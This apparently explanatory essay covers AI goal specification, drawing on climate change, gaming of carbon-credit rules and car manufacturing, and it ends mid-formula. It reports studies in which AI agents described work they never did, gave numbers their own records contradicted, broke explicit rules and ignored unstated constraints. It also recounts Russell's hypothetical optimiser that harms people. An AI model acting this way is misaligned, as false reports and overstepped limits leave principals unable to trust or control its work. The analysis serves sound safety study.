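# Why broad goals such as solving climate change are hard to give to AI systems

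## What it means to give an AI system a goal, and what a goal can leave out

Specification is the task of telling an AI system what its designers or users want from it. This was once mainly a concern for researchers who trained programs to play games or steer robots, but it now concerns anyone who uses an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal using tools such as files, websites or payments. A user can type "move our customer records to the new database" or, in principle, "solve climate change", and the agent will start work. But nobody who states a large goal knows all the work it will take or everything that work will affect, so the instruction leaves out things that matter.

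In economics, the principal is the person or organisation that delegates a task. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) applies the term to AI. For an AI system to do what the principal wants, she has to work out what that is and convey it, and the system has to turn what it received into the right actions. Parts of the goal can be left out before the system does anything, both while the principal is working out what she wants and when she puts it into words.

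Korinek and Balwit also point out that delegation requires giving the agent some discretion. An agent that may do only what the principal spelled out cannot use its better knowledge or extra time, which were the reasons for delegating. So a gap in a goal is a problem only if the agent can fill it in a way the principal would hate.

### Rewards and instructions

People give goals to AI systems in two ways. In the older one, a designer writes a reward function, a formula that scores what the system does with a number. Training then adjusts the system over many attempts to find the behaviour with the highest expected total reward, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where r₁ is the reward at the first step and r_T the reward at the last. Anything the formula leaves out adds zero to that total.

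Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, use the example of a robot that has to move a mug to distinguish three levels of specification. The *ideal specification* is what the designer wants, which is for the robot to put the mug in its new place within a certain time without breaking the mug or anything else. The *design specification* is what she programs, perhaps a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong spot. This formula would not penalise the robot for setting the mug down hard enough to crack it. The *revealed specification* is how the system behaves in the world. Often the designer learns only by watching this behaviour that her formula differed from what she wanted.

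Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, use the same terms, ideal and design specification, which they take from Ortega and Maini (2018). They note that games mostly avoid the problem, because a designer can write a formula for winning or losing at chess that leaves nothing out. Few tasks outside games have a goal that can be written this completely.

The newer way to give an AI system a goal is to write an instruction in ordinary language to a model that has already been trained. The model takes the instruction as input text, which does not change its internal numbers. Its response depends on that text and on everything it learned in training about what people who write such sentences tend to want. The model can therefore guess at details missing from the instruction, whereas details missing from a reward function have no effect on the reward.

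Models often guess correctly what a prompt leaves out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by writing 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, including a travel adviser, and omitting some of them from the prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the models still met the omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for formatting requirements but 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning about bad weather. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are out of date. It seems more likely to remain true that models guess best what nearly everyone wants nearly all the time. A large goal includes much that is specific to whoever sets it, which a model is less likely to guess.

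Developers now rely on this guessing. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, says the company wants its models to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

Developers also combine the two ways of giving a goal in one system, using rewards to train a model that later receives instructions. A flaw in the reward can then affect how the model interprets any user's instructions.

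### A goal with nothing left out

The ideal and the design specification nearly coincide when a mathematician writes a conjecture in the language of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, and asks an AI system for a proof that Lean accepts. The goal settles what counts as success, and Lean can test for it in moments. Any valid proof will do, however the system found it and however strange it looks. The work changes nothing in the world apart from the computing bill, and it ends when Lean accepts the proof. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs of this kind for several major conjectures that had been open for decades.

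Even the goal of proving a conjecture in Lean can leave out a little. Somebody has to translate the conjecture into Lean's language, and if they get a definition wrong, a valid proof will be of a different theorem. The goal also doesn't include explaining why the conjecture holds, which a mathematician may have hoped to learn. Still, these omissions are small, and experts can check a definition of a few lines.

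No program can check whether an AI system has met the goal "solve climate change." The methods matter about as much as the result, because they affect everyone's food, heating and jobs. It also isn't obvious when the work would be finished.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think AI systems do worse on open-ended tasks than on verifiable ones, where success is easy to check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they wrote in November 2026 of a "growing chasm" in performance between the two.

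AI agents have also done better in recent research tests when a fixed measure defined success. *REE* (Xuan, 2026) describes 100 research problems in which an agent has up to 12 hours to improve a working solution, and a fixed measure is used to score the result. An agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 beat an established expert solution on 86% of the problems, and one built on GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81%. The tasks in *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) have no such measure. Each agent got a scientific paper and a direction to pursue, and had to write the follow-up paper. The scientists who supplied the directions also supplied conditions that any acceptable follow-up must meet, and none of the 135 submissions met them all.

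Kapoor and Narayanan also contributed to the most detailed of these tests, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an agent with six days and $3,000 of model use. The papers' own authors then reviewed the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers scored their results 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

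This evidence is limited because two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were grading a machine's answer to a question they had spent months on. The agents also ran on older models than the two in REE. The results don't yet show that the gap is growing. Showing that would require repeating the same open-ended test over several generations of models, which the group says it plans to do.

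An open-ended task can also go badly for reasons unrelated to what its instructions leave out. Of the 135 follow-up papers that Welleck reports on, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that its own records contradicted. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues broke explicit rules, including a limit on length. They also asked AI reviewers for comments through dozens of revisions, responded by adding caveats, and never got an acceptance. It isn't clear that better wording would have prevented these failures. The gap between results on checkable and open-ended tasks is therefore good evidence that a checkable goal greatly helps an AI system, but only partial evidence about what happens when a principal leaves something out.

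### Ambiguous, vague, underspecified and misspecified goals

A goal can be defective in four ways that people often confuse. For example, a host who wants her crystal wine glasses clean and undamaged for a dinner might give a household robot any of these instructions.

| Instruction | Defect | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean my glasses." | Ambiguous | The words have two separate readings, and the robot polishes her spectacles. |
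| "Get the wine glasses reasonably clean." | Vague | There is one reading, but no line where "reasonably clean" begins. |
| "Wash all the wine glasses." | Underspecified | The words are clear. They allow washing by hand, and they also allow a hot dishwasher, which clouds crystal. |
| "Run all the wine glasses through the hottest dishwasher programme." | Misspecified | The words are clear, and a robot that follows them exactly ruins the glasses. |

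An underspecified goal allows outcomes or methods that the principal would reject. A misspecified goal asks for the wrong thing, even if the agent follows it exactly. The difference is whether any way of obeying would satisfy the principal. "Wash all the wine glasses" is underspecified because some ways of obeying it are fine, so a careful or lucky robot can still please the host. The instruction to use the hottest programme is misspecified because the robot can please her only by disobeying it.

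Rudner and Toner describe a real case of misspecification. Amazon built a tool to rate job applicants and trained it on the résumés of people it had hired before. The company wanted strong candidates, but it had specified resemblance to past hires. The tool correctly learned to rate applicants by that resemblance, and it marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

An ambiguous or vague goal is usually underspecified as well, since the principal would reject some of its readings. Papers draw these distinctions differently. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, use "underspecification" only for requests that lack critical information and treat double meanings as a separate problem. Yang and colleagues also define underspecification as leaving out essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. Kenton and colleagues use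 "misspecification" for any mistake that opens a gap between the ideal and the design specification, which covers most of the table.

Underspecified instructions deserve the most attention because nothing in them looks wrong, whereas a phrase such as "my glasses" at least invites a question. Pu and colleagues encountered this problem when they deleted details from office tasks to test how agents would respond. Without the age range, "find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "find me all users", which is a sensible request for something else. They had to exclude such cases from their test because an agent that did the wrong task would have done exactly what it was told. They also found that replacing a detail with a loose phrase such as "the file" could hurt an agent's performance more than deleting it. Agents often made a confident wrong assumption about the loose phrase, but they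 sometimes noticed a missing detail and asked about it.

### The parts of a task's scope

A clear sentence can leave out parts of a task's scope, which is everything the task involves. The earlier request to move a company's customer records to a new database is an example.

The *subtasks* are the pieces of work that must be done for the whole task to succeed. Copying the records is one, but somebody must also match the old fields to the new ones, test the result and warn the sales team. The request doesn't include these other steps.

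The *permitted means* are the resources the agent may use and the actions it may take to reach the goal. For example, it may or may not be allowed to open payment details or buy a conversion tool on the company's card.

*Side effects* are changes that pursuing the goal causes but that are not part of the goal. For instance, the new database might send every customer a welcome message, or the website might be down for an afternoon. The principal would accept some side effects but not others.

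*Trade-offs* arise when two things the principal wants conflict, such as speed and accuracy when thousands of records contain small errors. Korinek and Balwit observe that people weigh such aims against each other automatically and often without noticing, which helps explain why they rarely include the weights in their requests.

The *stopping point* is where the work should end. A job that moves records to a new system might end when the records are there, or when the old system is gone. An agent can stop too late, for example by deleting an archive that the company meant to keep, or it can stop too early. In experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, both agents stopped early, with over half of their model budget unspent and papers that fell short of their own standard.

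An AI agent fails in different ways depending on whether a task's goal, context or constraints are unclear or missing. Constraints are rules about what the agent may do, what it may access and what it must preserve. The clearest evidence comes from *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used 48 computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a folder or transcribing audio. Each task had a full version and versions with the goal, context or constraints unclear or missing. *AM-Bench* tested five models in four software set-ups, for a total of 20,160 runs, and scored separately whether the agent finished the job and whether it kept to the constraints of the *full* version.

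| Version of the task | Finished the job | Kept to the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Everything stated | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% |

The agents mostly failed to finish when the goal was missing, which a principal would notice. When the constraints were missing, they finished as often as usual, but no run both finished the job and respected those constraints.

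The 4.7% figure is harsh, and partly an artefact of the test's design. Huang and colleagues deliberately put forbidden tools within the agents' reach and marked the agents against rules that nobody had told them. An ordinary office has fewer traps, but a principal there who forgets to mention a limit will probably still get back a finished job and have no particular reason to check how the agent did it.

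### Three reasons why something is missing

Suppose the host said "wash all the wine glasses", the robot used the dishwasher, and the crystal is now cloudy. She could have contributed to the damage in three ways, depending on what she had in mind, though the instruction and the damage are the same in each case.

She may have known that heat clouds crystal but not said so. People often leave out requirements, even when they have the full instructions in front of them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which people who had to pass on complete instructions through a chat window included everything only 34% of the time. People leave things out partly from carelessness and partly because they reasonably expect the listener to fill in the obvious. An *unsaid* requirement at least exists in someone's head, so the listener can guess it or ask about it.

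Or she may have known about the risk and never decided whether avoiding it was worth an hour at the sink. Korinek and Balwit say that human goals are often amorphous, and that it is hard to align a system with a principal who is not sure what she wants. When a matter is *undecided*, there is no right answer for the robot to guess. Asking her can still help, but she then has to make a decision she had put off, and she might decide differently next week.

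Or she may never have heard that dishwashers harm crystal. Economists call this unawareness, and distinguish it from being unsure how likely something is. Kenton and colleagues list it among the ways a reward function can go wrong, because the function then lacks important details that "did not occur to the designer". Rudner and Toner expect it most where a system works at a scale beyond human experience or where its actions have subtle later effects. It also happens in small matters, as when a developer's travel adviser does not mention visas, an example from Yang and colleagues. Visas matter only for trips abroad, so a developer who tests the adviser on a few domestic trips will not notice the omission.

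The difference shows when the robot asks, "May I use the dishwasher?" The host who left the requirement unsaid says no. The undecided host has to think about it. The host who never thought of the danger says yes, so the robot now has her explicit permission to do something that would ruin the glasses. To get a useful answer from her, the robot would have to know about the danger itself and mention it when asking.

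This limits what the experiments on missing information can show. Huang and colleagues and Pu and colleagues both start from a complete task and remove something, so somebody always has the full version. Pu and colleagues also supply a simulated user who knows every deleted detail and will give it to an agent that asks. This is a fair model of a principal who knew the details but didn't state them. With a goal like solving climate change, much of what is missing was never part of anyone's full version, so no simulated user could be given those answers.

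## Climate change: when it is unclear what would count as success

Climate change often comes up in discussions of what very capable AI systems might do for the world. It is also a common example of a goal that could go badly wrong, largely because of a New York Times article by Stuart Russell (2019), a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell imagined a superintelligent climate control system whose job is to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial concentration. The system works out that it can do this by reducing the human population to zero.

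Russell gave the same example on BBC Radio 4. According to Wells in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity's downfall?*, he then considered a ban on killing. The system might then persuade people to have fewer children, which would also eventually leave nobody alive.

The system in this story is the older kind, which gets its goal as a formula. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this the standard model of AI and argues that building machines this way is a mistake.

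### Forbidding one thing at a time

The ban on killing fails for a reason that applies to bans in general, because it removes some plans without changing how the rest are scored. The system picks the available plan with the highest score, which here depends only on how little carbon dioxide the plan leaves in the air. People still affect the score only as a source of carbon dioxide, so having fewer of them raises it, however that happens. The best remaining plan is therefore likely to resemble the banned one.

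Russell gives a longer example of this in an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022). Someone asks a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and it finds a chemical reaction that does so very efficiently but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The person tells it to leave the oxygen alone, and the next reaction poisons the fish. A rule to protect the fish leaves the seaweed at risk, "and on and on". Bans like these can work if the harmful plans that score higher than the good ones are few enough to list. Even an incomplete list can make a bad outcome less bad.

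Killing everyone is the weaker half of Russell's climate story, partly because it wouldn't work. The IPCC, the UN's scientific panel on climate change, estimated in 2013 that 15 to 40% of emitted carbon dioxide stays in the air for more than a thousand years. The concentration would remain above its old level long after everyone had died, so the system would still have to remove carbon from the air on an enormous scale.

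Persuading people to have smaller families is harder to dismiss. Persuasion is legal, and some people already have fewer children for the sake of the climate. In *The climate mitigation gap*, Wynes and Nicholas (2017) ranked having one fewer child first among the ways a person in a rich country can cut emissions. Other people find the suggestion repugnant. Hardly anyone wants the population to reach zero, but people disagree about whether encouraging smaller families is acceptable, and a designer would have to settle that disagreement about values before writing a rule.

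### Four definitions of "solved"

Russell's system had a definite target, but the governments that negotiate climate treaties have used several. In the 1992 UN climate convention, they agreed to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that avoids "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but did not specify that level. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, they agreed to keep warming well below 2°C, to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, and to balance emissions and removals in the second half of the century. Economists often prefer to aim for the path that minimises the sum of the damage from warming and the cost of preventing it.

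| "Solved" means | Where the world stands | A way to meet it that many people would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide back at about 280 parts per million | 424 parts per million in 2024 | Turn farmland over to plants that absorb carbon |
| Warming held below 1.5°C or 2°C | About 1.4°C of human-caused warming in 2024 | Reflect sunlight and go on emitting |
| Net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by a set date | About 42 billion tonnes emitted in 2025 | Emit at the full rate until just before the date |
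| Least total cost of damage and prevention | No agreed figure | Abandon places whose losses are small in money |

The World Meteorological Organization reported the concentration, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024* (Forster et al., 2025) estimated the warming, and the Global Carbon Project estimated the emissions. Even the temperature limit depends on the period over which warming is averaged. 2024 was about 1.55°C warmer than the late nineteenth century, but scientists generally read the Paris limits as averages over decades, so one hot year does not breach them.

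A net-zero date doesn't determine how much the world emits before then, and warming depends mostly on that total. The IPCC's best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45°C. If emissions fall in a straight line from 42 billion tonnes a year in 2026 to zero in 2050, the total is 42 × 24 ÷ 2, or about 500 billion tonnes, which adds 0.23°C. If they instead stay at 42 billion tonnes a year until 2050 and then drop straight to zero, the total is about 1,000 billion tonnes, which adds 0.45°C. Temperatures wouldn't fall much after net zero, so a world that reached it at 3°C of warming would stay near 3°C for a very long time.

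The economists' definition measures everything on one scale, but somebody has to choose how much each thing counts. William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for this kind of modelling, calculated in the 2010s that the best path led to about 3.5°C of warming in 2100. *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets* (Hänsel et al., 2020) updated the climate science and damage estimates in his model and ran it with different experts' views on how much future generations should count. Staying within 2°C was optimal under about three quarters of those views, and staying within 1.5°C was optimal under about a third. An AI system that minimised total cost would need one of these views as an input, and the instruction "solve climate change" doesn't specify which.

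### Reflecting sunlight

Solar geoengineering succeeds by one of these definitions and fails by others. In the most studied version, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it would form a haze of fine droplets that reflects some sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the world cooled by about half a degree for a year or so.

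The method would also be cheap. Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs in the first 15 years of deployment*, estimated an average cost of about $2.25 billion a year for a programme that starts small and grows. Replacing the world's power stations, vehicles and furnaces costs trillions. A system with the goal of holding warming below 1.5°C at the lowest cost would therefore rank this plan near the top. It could do so without any ill will towards people, and the plan would not break a rule against killing them.

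The plan could succeed within a few years under the temperature definition, but it would achieve almost nothing under the concentration definition, because the carbon dioxide would remain and the oceans would keep absorbing it and becoming more acidic. It wouldn't bring net zero any closer, and might delay it if governments felt less pressure to cut emissions. It is uncertain whether the plan would reduce total damage. Most people would probably gain from lower temperatures, but rainfall would also shift, and some regions could lose.

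The droplets also fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them for as long as carbon dioxide levels stayed high. If the flights stopped, the warming that the haze had prevented would arrive quickly. *Transient climate–carbon simulations of planetary geoengineering* (Matthews and Caldeira, 2007) found that temperatures could rise up to 20 times as fast as they were rising when the paper was published. Species and farms that might cope with 2°C of warming over a century would have far more trouble with the same warming over a decade or two.

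*The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) argues that people have overstated this danger. It points out that a brief interruption would do little harm, and that any country able to restart the flights would have a strong reason to. Spare aircraft in several countries would make a lasting stop unlikely. The case that the risk is manageable is reasonable, but it depends on institutions that would have to last for generations. A goal stated as a temperature limit doesn't include building those institutions, and measuring the temperature wouldn't show whether they existed.

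### A wicked problem

Rittel and Webber described this kind of difficulty in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They contrasted "tame" problems, such as solving an equation or finding checkmate in five moves, with "wicked" problems, such as reducing poverty or crime. Someone working on a tame problem can write down everything she needs to know before starting and can tell when she has finished. Proving a theorem in Lean is tame in this sense.

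A wicked problem cannot be stated completely, because any description of it already points to a solution. If climate change is an excess of carbon dioxide, the remedy is to stop emitting it or take it out of the air. If it is an excess of heat, reflecting sunlight looks like an answer. If it is harm to people, sea walls, air conditioning and higher incomes in poor countries all count as progress. A principal who picks one of these descriptions has made much of the decision about what to do before any AI system starts work.

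Rittel and Webber added that wicked problems have no natural stopping point. Planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. They also cannot experiment freely, since every serious attempt affects people's lives in ways that nobody can undo. Different groups judge the results by different standards, and no one has the authority to declare one standard correct. Small island states pressed hard for the 1.5°C limit because 2°C of warming might put some of them under water. Countries that depend on oil exports have tended to see the costs differently.

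Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012), in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, argue that climate change is worse than an ordinary wicked problem in four ways. Time is running out. The people trying to solve the problem are also causing it. No central authority governs global emissions. And governments keep putting off action even though delay harms their own long-term interests.

Some scholars think the label does more harm than good. Turnbull and Hoppe (2019), in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, argue that problems don't divide neatly into tame and wicked, and that calling one wicked can make ordinary political disagreement sound mysterious. That seems fair, and parts of climate policy are quite tame. For example, an engineer can measure whether a new turbine blade produces more electricity. But the criticism doesn't remove the central difficulty. "Solve climate change" leaves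 out much that people have not yet decided, so those who disagree politically about what to do will still give an AI system different instructions.

### Paying factories to destroy a gas

A narrow, measurable target is not necessarily safer than a sweeping goal. The UN tried one in the Clean Development Mechanism, part of the Kyoto Protocol. A project in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it prevented, or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas. Buyers of these credits in rich countries could then emit that much more.

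Some of the cheapest credits came from HFC-23, a waste gas that forms when factories make the refrigerant HCFC-22. According to the UNFCCC's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)*, which experts advising the UN scheme produced in November 2010, a tonne of HFC-23 has 11,700 times the warming effect of a tonne of carbon dioxide. Leaving aside small deductions, a plant that destroyed all its waste gas earned

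credits = Q × w × 11,700

where Q is the tonnes of HCFC-22 it made and w is the tonnes of HFC-23 that formed per tonne of HCFC-22. With 1,000 tonnes of refrigerant and a waste rate of 3%, that comes to 351,000 credits. If the same plant improved its process and got the waste rate down to 1.1%, it would earn about 129,000. The formula therefore penalised the owner for running a cleaner plant.

By late 2010, 19 of these projects had received 52% of all the credits the scheme had issued. In a guide reprinted as EUbusiness' *Emissions Trading* (2010), the European Commission put the projects' revenue at up to 78 times the cost of building and running them.

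This happened even though the scheme's experts had discussed the incentive in its early years and the UN had added two caps. A plant could claim credits for no more HCFC-22 than it had made in its highest-output year from 2000 to 2004. The waste rate used to calculate its credits could not exceed 3% or its lowest annual rate from those years, whichever was lower.

The plants then ran close to the caps. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) gives the clearest account, as part of the campaign group's request that the UN change the rules. Most plants kept their waste rate at or just above the maximum that earned credits, although their rates had varied widely before the scheme. One made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its annual limit, then cut back or shut down, and restarted on the first day of the next crediting year. Two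 other plants hit their limits early, and both produced much less waste gas per tonne of refrigerant during the periods when they could earn no credits. At one, the rate fell to 1.1%. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, also found that plants made significantly less HFC-23 when it earned no credits.

This evidence is limited, since the periods without credits account for only two of the 162 monitoring reports that Carbon Market Watch examined. The UNFCCC panel confirmed the complaints about specific plants but found that some other plants did the opposite. It also offered possible innocent explanations, such as a plant scheduling its yearly maintenance for after it had reached its limit. Still, the panel agreed that the credits strongly discouraged plants from reducing their waste further, and it recommended new rules.

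Russian plants earned credits under a parallel scheme with weaker oversight, and their output gives some idea of what the caps had prevented. *Joint Implementation has undermined global climate ambition, study finds* (Davis, 2015) reports that three chemical plants dropped the safeguards in 2011 and raised their output of waste gases to unprecedented levels. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) reports that one plant's waste rate for a different gas, sulphur hexafluoride, rose from 2% to 16.9%. The caps limited the damage where they applied, but plants still profited most by making as much waste gas as the rules would credit, much as carmakers have tuned engines to emission tests. Without caps, the most profitable amount was as much as a plant could make.

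The harm came from the credits, not from the extra waste gas, which the plants burned before it could warm the planet. If a plant made a tonne of gas only to destroy it, whoever bought the credit could emit more even though no one had emitted less.

The UN suspended the rules in 2010. According to CDM Watch (2011), the next version would have lowered the maximum waste rate to 1% or 1.4%, while campaigners had asked for 0.2%. The European Union banned the credits from its carbon market from May 2013 (IISD, 2011). Ending the payments also carried a risk. In *China threatens massive venting of super greenhouse gases*, the campaign group EIA accused China of threatening to release the gas unless rich countries kept paying far more than it cost to destroy.

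### Land, food and wildlife

Better rules could reduce the flaw in the HFC-23 scheme, but some measures have side effects even when they work as intended. Many plans for limiting warming to 1.5°C rely on growing crops for energy and burying the carbon released when power stations burn them. The IPCC's *Global Warming of 1.5°C* (2018) found that such plans could need up to 6 million square kilometres of additional land for energy crops by 2050, nearly twice the area of India. Its 2022 report on mitigation warned that energy crops and tree planting, if done badly, can harm biodiversity, food and water supplies, and local people, especially at large scale and where land rights are insecure.

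The IPCC also finds that many climate measures have other benefits, such as cleaner air. Warming itself threatens harvests and wildlife, however, so it is hard to protect them with a simple prohibition. A rule against reducing anyone's food supply would forbid some large plantations, but it would also forbid doing nothing about warming. An AI system planning for the climate would have to trade some harms against others, and people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about which trade-offs to make.

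### The example without the killing

No current model would behave like the AI in Russell's story. If a user asks one to restore the pre-industrial concentration of carbon dioxide, it will propose clean energy, forests and machines that capture carbon. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected to such stories long before these models existed. He thought that a program clever enough to subvert human society to achieve a goal would have to understand that it was causing people problems. Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that the program might understand this perfectly well, but nothing in its goal would make those problems matter to it.

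Russell's reply holds for a system that only maximises a formula. It is weaker for a language model that receives the goal as a sentence, although how well such models understand what people intend is a separate question. Understanding the intention may not be enough either. The managers of the HFC-23 plants presumably knew that the credits existed to slow global warming, but some still produced waste gas for the money. Training that rewards a measured result could similarly lead a language model to aim at the measure rather than the intended goal.

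A less dramatic failure is much more likely. Suppose an energy ministry asks a capable and well-meaning model for the cheapest way to bring the country to net zero by 2050. The model might recommend closing the steelworks and importing steel, because national emissions accounts leave out emissions from making goods abroad. It might recommend burning imported wood, which counts as zero in the importing country's accounts because the rules assign the carbon to the country where the trees were cut. It might cover the remaining emissions with cheap carbon credits, some of which represent reductions that never happened. The plan would be legal and would meet the goal as the ministry stated it.

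A good model might check with the ministry whether the goal covers the world's emissions or only those in the ministry's own accounts. The ministry could answer that, but a proposal from the model to reflect sunlight would be harder to answer, because the decision would also affect rainfall in countries that had no part in setting the goal.

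## Vehicle manufacturing: when the product is clear but the work is not

People can agree on what counts as a working car much more easily than on what counts as solving climate change. A working car starts, steers, stops and carries people, and anyone can check this in an afternoon. There is some room for disagreement if the request is to "build a better car", since "better" might mean safer, cheaper or cleaner. But the main difficulty is that nobody knows everything that has to happen before a car leaves the factory, so a person who asks an AI system to make one leaves nearly all of the work unspecified.

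### Following a headlight

A car has about 30,000 parts, according to *Suppliers, Not Subcontractors* (2024), an article on Toyota's own news site, Toyota Times. Toyota buys parts directly from some 400 companies in Japan, which have their own suppliers, and the whole chain includes about 60,000 firms. An electric car has about 11,000 parts, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate cited in Xataka On's *Toyota Has Long Embraced the 'Kaizen' Philosophy*. To be sold in the European Union, a new model must also meet more than 70 safety, environmental and technical requirements.

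Making a Toyota headlight involves at least four layers of suppliers. One company assembles it, another makes the lens, another finishes the lens's surface, and a fourth makes the coating for that finish. Each makes decisions that a person ordering a car would never think to mention.

Most lens makers use polycarbonate, a plastic that survives flying stones better than glass but turns yellow in sunlight. The lens therefore needs a protective coating, a subtask that a glass lens would not have created. Someone has to decide how many years of sun and road salt the coating must withstand. If it is designed to last five years, the headlight will pass every factory inspection but grow dim in its eighth year. The coating manufacturer decides how to protect its workers from fumes and what to do with leftover solvent. The headlight manufacturer decides whether to seal the lamps in, which keeps water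 out but can force the owner to replace the whole headlight when one lamp fails. Someone also has to decide how bright the beam should be, because a brighter beam helps the driver but dazzles people coming the other way.

Toyota cannot settle all this itself because, according to Toyota Times, it can discuss transactions directly only with its first layer of suppliers. Prices further down are confidential, and interfering with them could count as an abuse of Toyota's bargaining power. An AI agent that did Toyota's purchasing would face the same restriction.

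Specifications can also include too much. Toyota's staff look for standards that are stricter than they need to be, such as requiring repairs to small blemishes on the underside of a seat, where no customer will see them. According to Xataka On, Toyota's electric bZ4X has a type of steel bar that the company traditionally used to reduce vibration from combustion engines, even though the car has no combustion engine.

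### Knowledge that nobody holds in full

Leonard Read, an American campaigner for free markets, made this point about pencils in his essay *I, Pencil* (1958), arguing that no single person knows how to make one. The work includes felling cedar, mining graphite and making the saws and ships these jobs require, and most of the people involved don't know they are helping to make pencils.

The economist Friedrich Hayek explained how such work gets done anyway in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much useful knowledge consists of local facts that change daily, such as which machine is idle or which delivery is late, and no central planner can collect them all. Prices let people respond to facts they don't know. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers across the world use less of it without hearing about the mine.

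An AI system told to build a car could rely on prices too, by buying headlights instead of learning to make them. But a price covers only what somebody has to pay for. If a coating factory can pour its solvent into a river for free, its coating will be cheaper, and a system that looks for the lowest price will choose it.

AI systems can also process far more information than the planners Hayek had in mind, so the number of local facts is less of an obstacle than it was. Knowledge that nobody has written down is harder to get. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, people recognise a friend's face without being able to say how.

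General Motors had this problem after it opened a joint factory with Toyota in California in 1984. The factory soon made much better cars than GM's other plants, and GM tried to copy it. Jeffrey Liker, an engineer who studies Toyota, told the radio programme This American Life in 2010 that a GM vice president had ordered a manager to photograph every square inch of the factory and make another plant look the same. The copy didn't perform like the original. For example, Toyota gives its workers a cord to pull when they notice a problem, and a photograph of the cord doesn't show whether workers expect to be thanked or to get in trouble for pulling it.

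Machines can sometimes learn tacit knowledge. Programs now recognise faces very well because they learned from millions of pictures instead of written rules. A robot might learn a skilled assembler's touch in a similar way, but it would need recordings of the work, and somebody would first have to notice that the skill mattered.

### Correct parts, faulty car

Even a complete and correct specification for every part would not guarantee a good car. Suppose the gap between a door and the body depends on five parts in a row, each of which may be up to 0.2 mm larger or smaller than its drawing specifies. In the worst case, all five errors add up, and the gap is off by 5 × 0.2 = 1 mm. Independent errors usually cancel in part, so engineers often estimate the combined spread as √5 × 0.2, or about 0.45 mm. If the door seals properly only when the gap is within 0.5 mm of the design, nearly all the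 cars will be fine, but a few will leak even though every part in them passed inspection. The part specifications don't limit the combined error, and no supplier is responsible for it.

Faults like this can kill people when they involve safety systems. In 2014 GM began to recall about 2.6 million small cars because the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, for example when a heavy key ring pulled on it. This cut the engine and disabled the airbags. Keeping airbags off when the ignition is off makes sense in a parked car, but not in one travelling at speed. Anton Valukas, a lawyer who investigated the case for GM's board, found that engineers had treated the stalling as a customer convenience issue for years, partly because they didn't realise that the switch also disabled the airbags. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

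The switch itself was also defective, since it turned more easily than GM's specification allowed. But the engineers who knew about the defect could not judge how dangerous it was without knowing how another team's system depended on the switch. Similarly, a principal who divides a job among many AI agents needs somebody to check how the pieces fit together, even if each piece can be checked separately.

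### Meeting the carbon dioxide target

European carmakers have repeatedly met a clear target while achieving much less of its purpose. In 2009 the EU told them to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 130 grams per kilometre by 2015. They reached 127 grams in 2013. The EU's climate commissioner, Connie Hedegaard, said this showed "the efficiency of the EU's legislation in driving change" (quoted in Zemo's *EC welcomes new data*). By 2015 the average was 119.6 grams, according to the European Commission's *Reported CO2 emissions from new cars continue to fall* (2016).

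These figures came from a laboratory test dating from the 1970s. The European Court of Auditors' *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars* (2024) compared them with emissions on the road. From 2009 to 2019, emissions fell by 16% in the laboratory but by less than 7% on the road. The auditors concluded that this gap arose mainly because manufacturers had exploited loopholes in the test.

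The target itself also weakened one way of saving fuel. It allowed manufacturers of heavier cars to emit more:

limit = 130 + 0.0457 × (M − 1,372)

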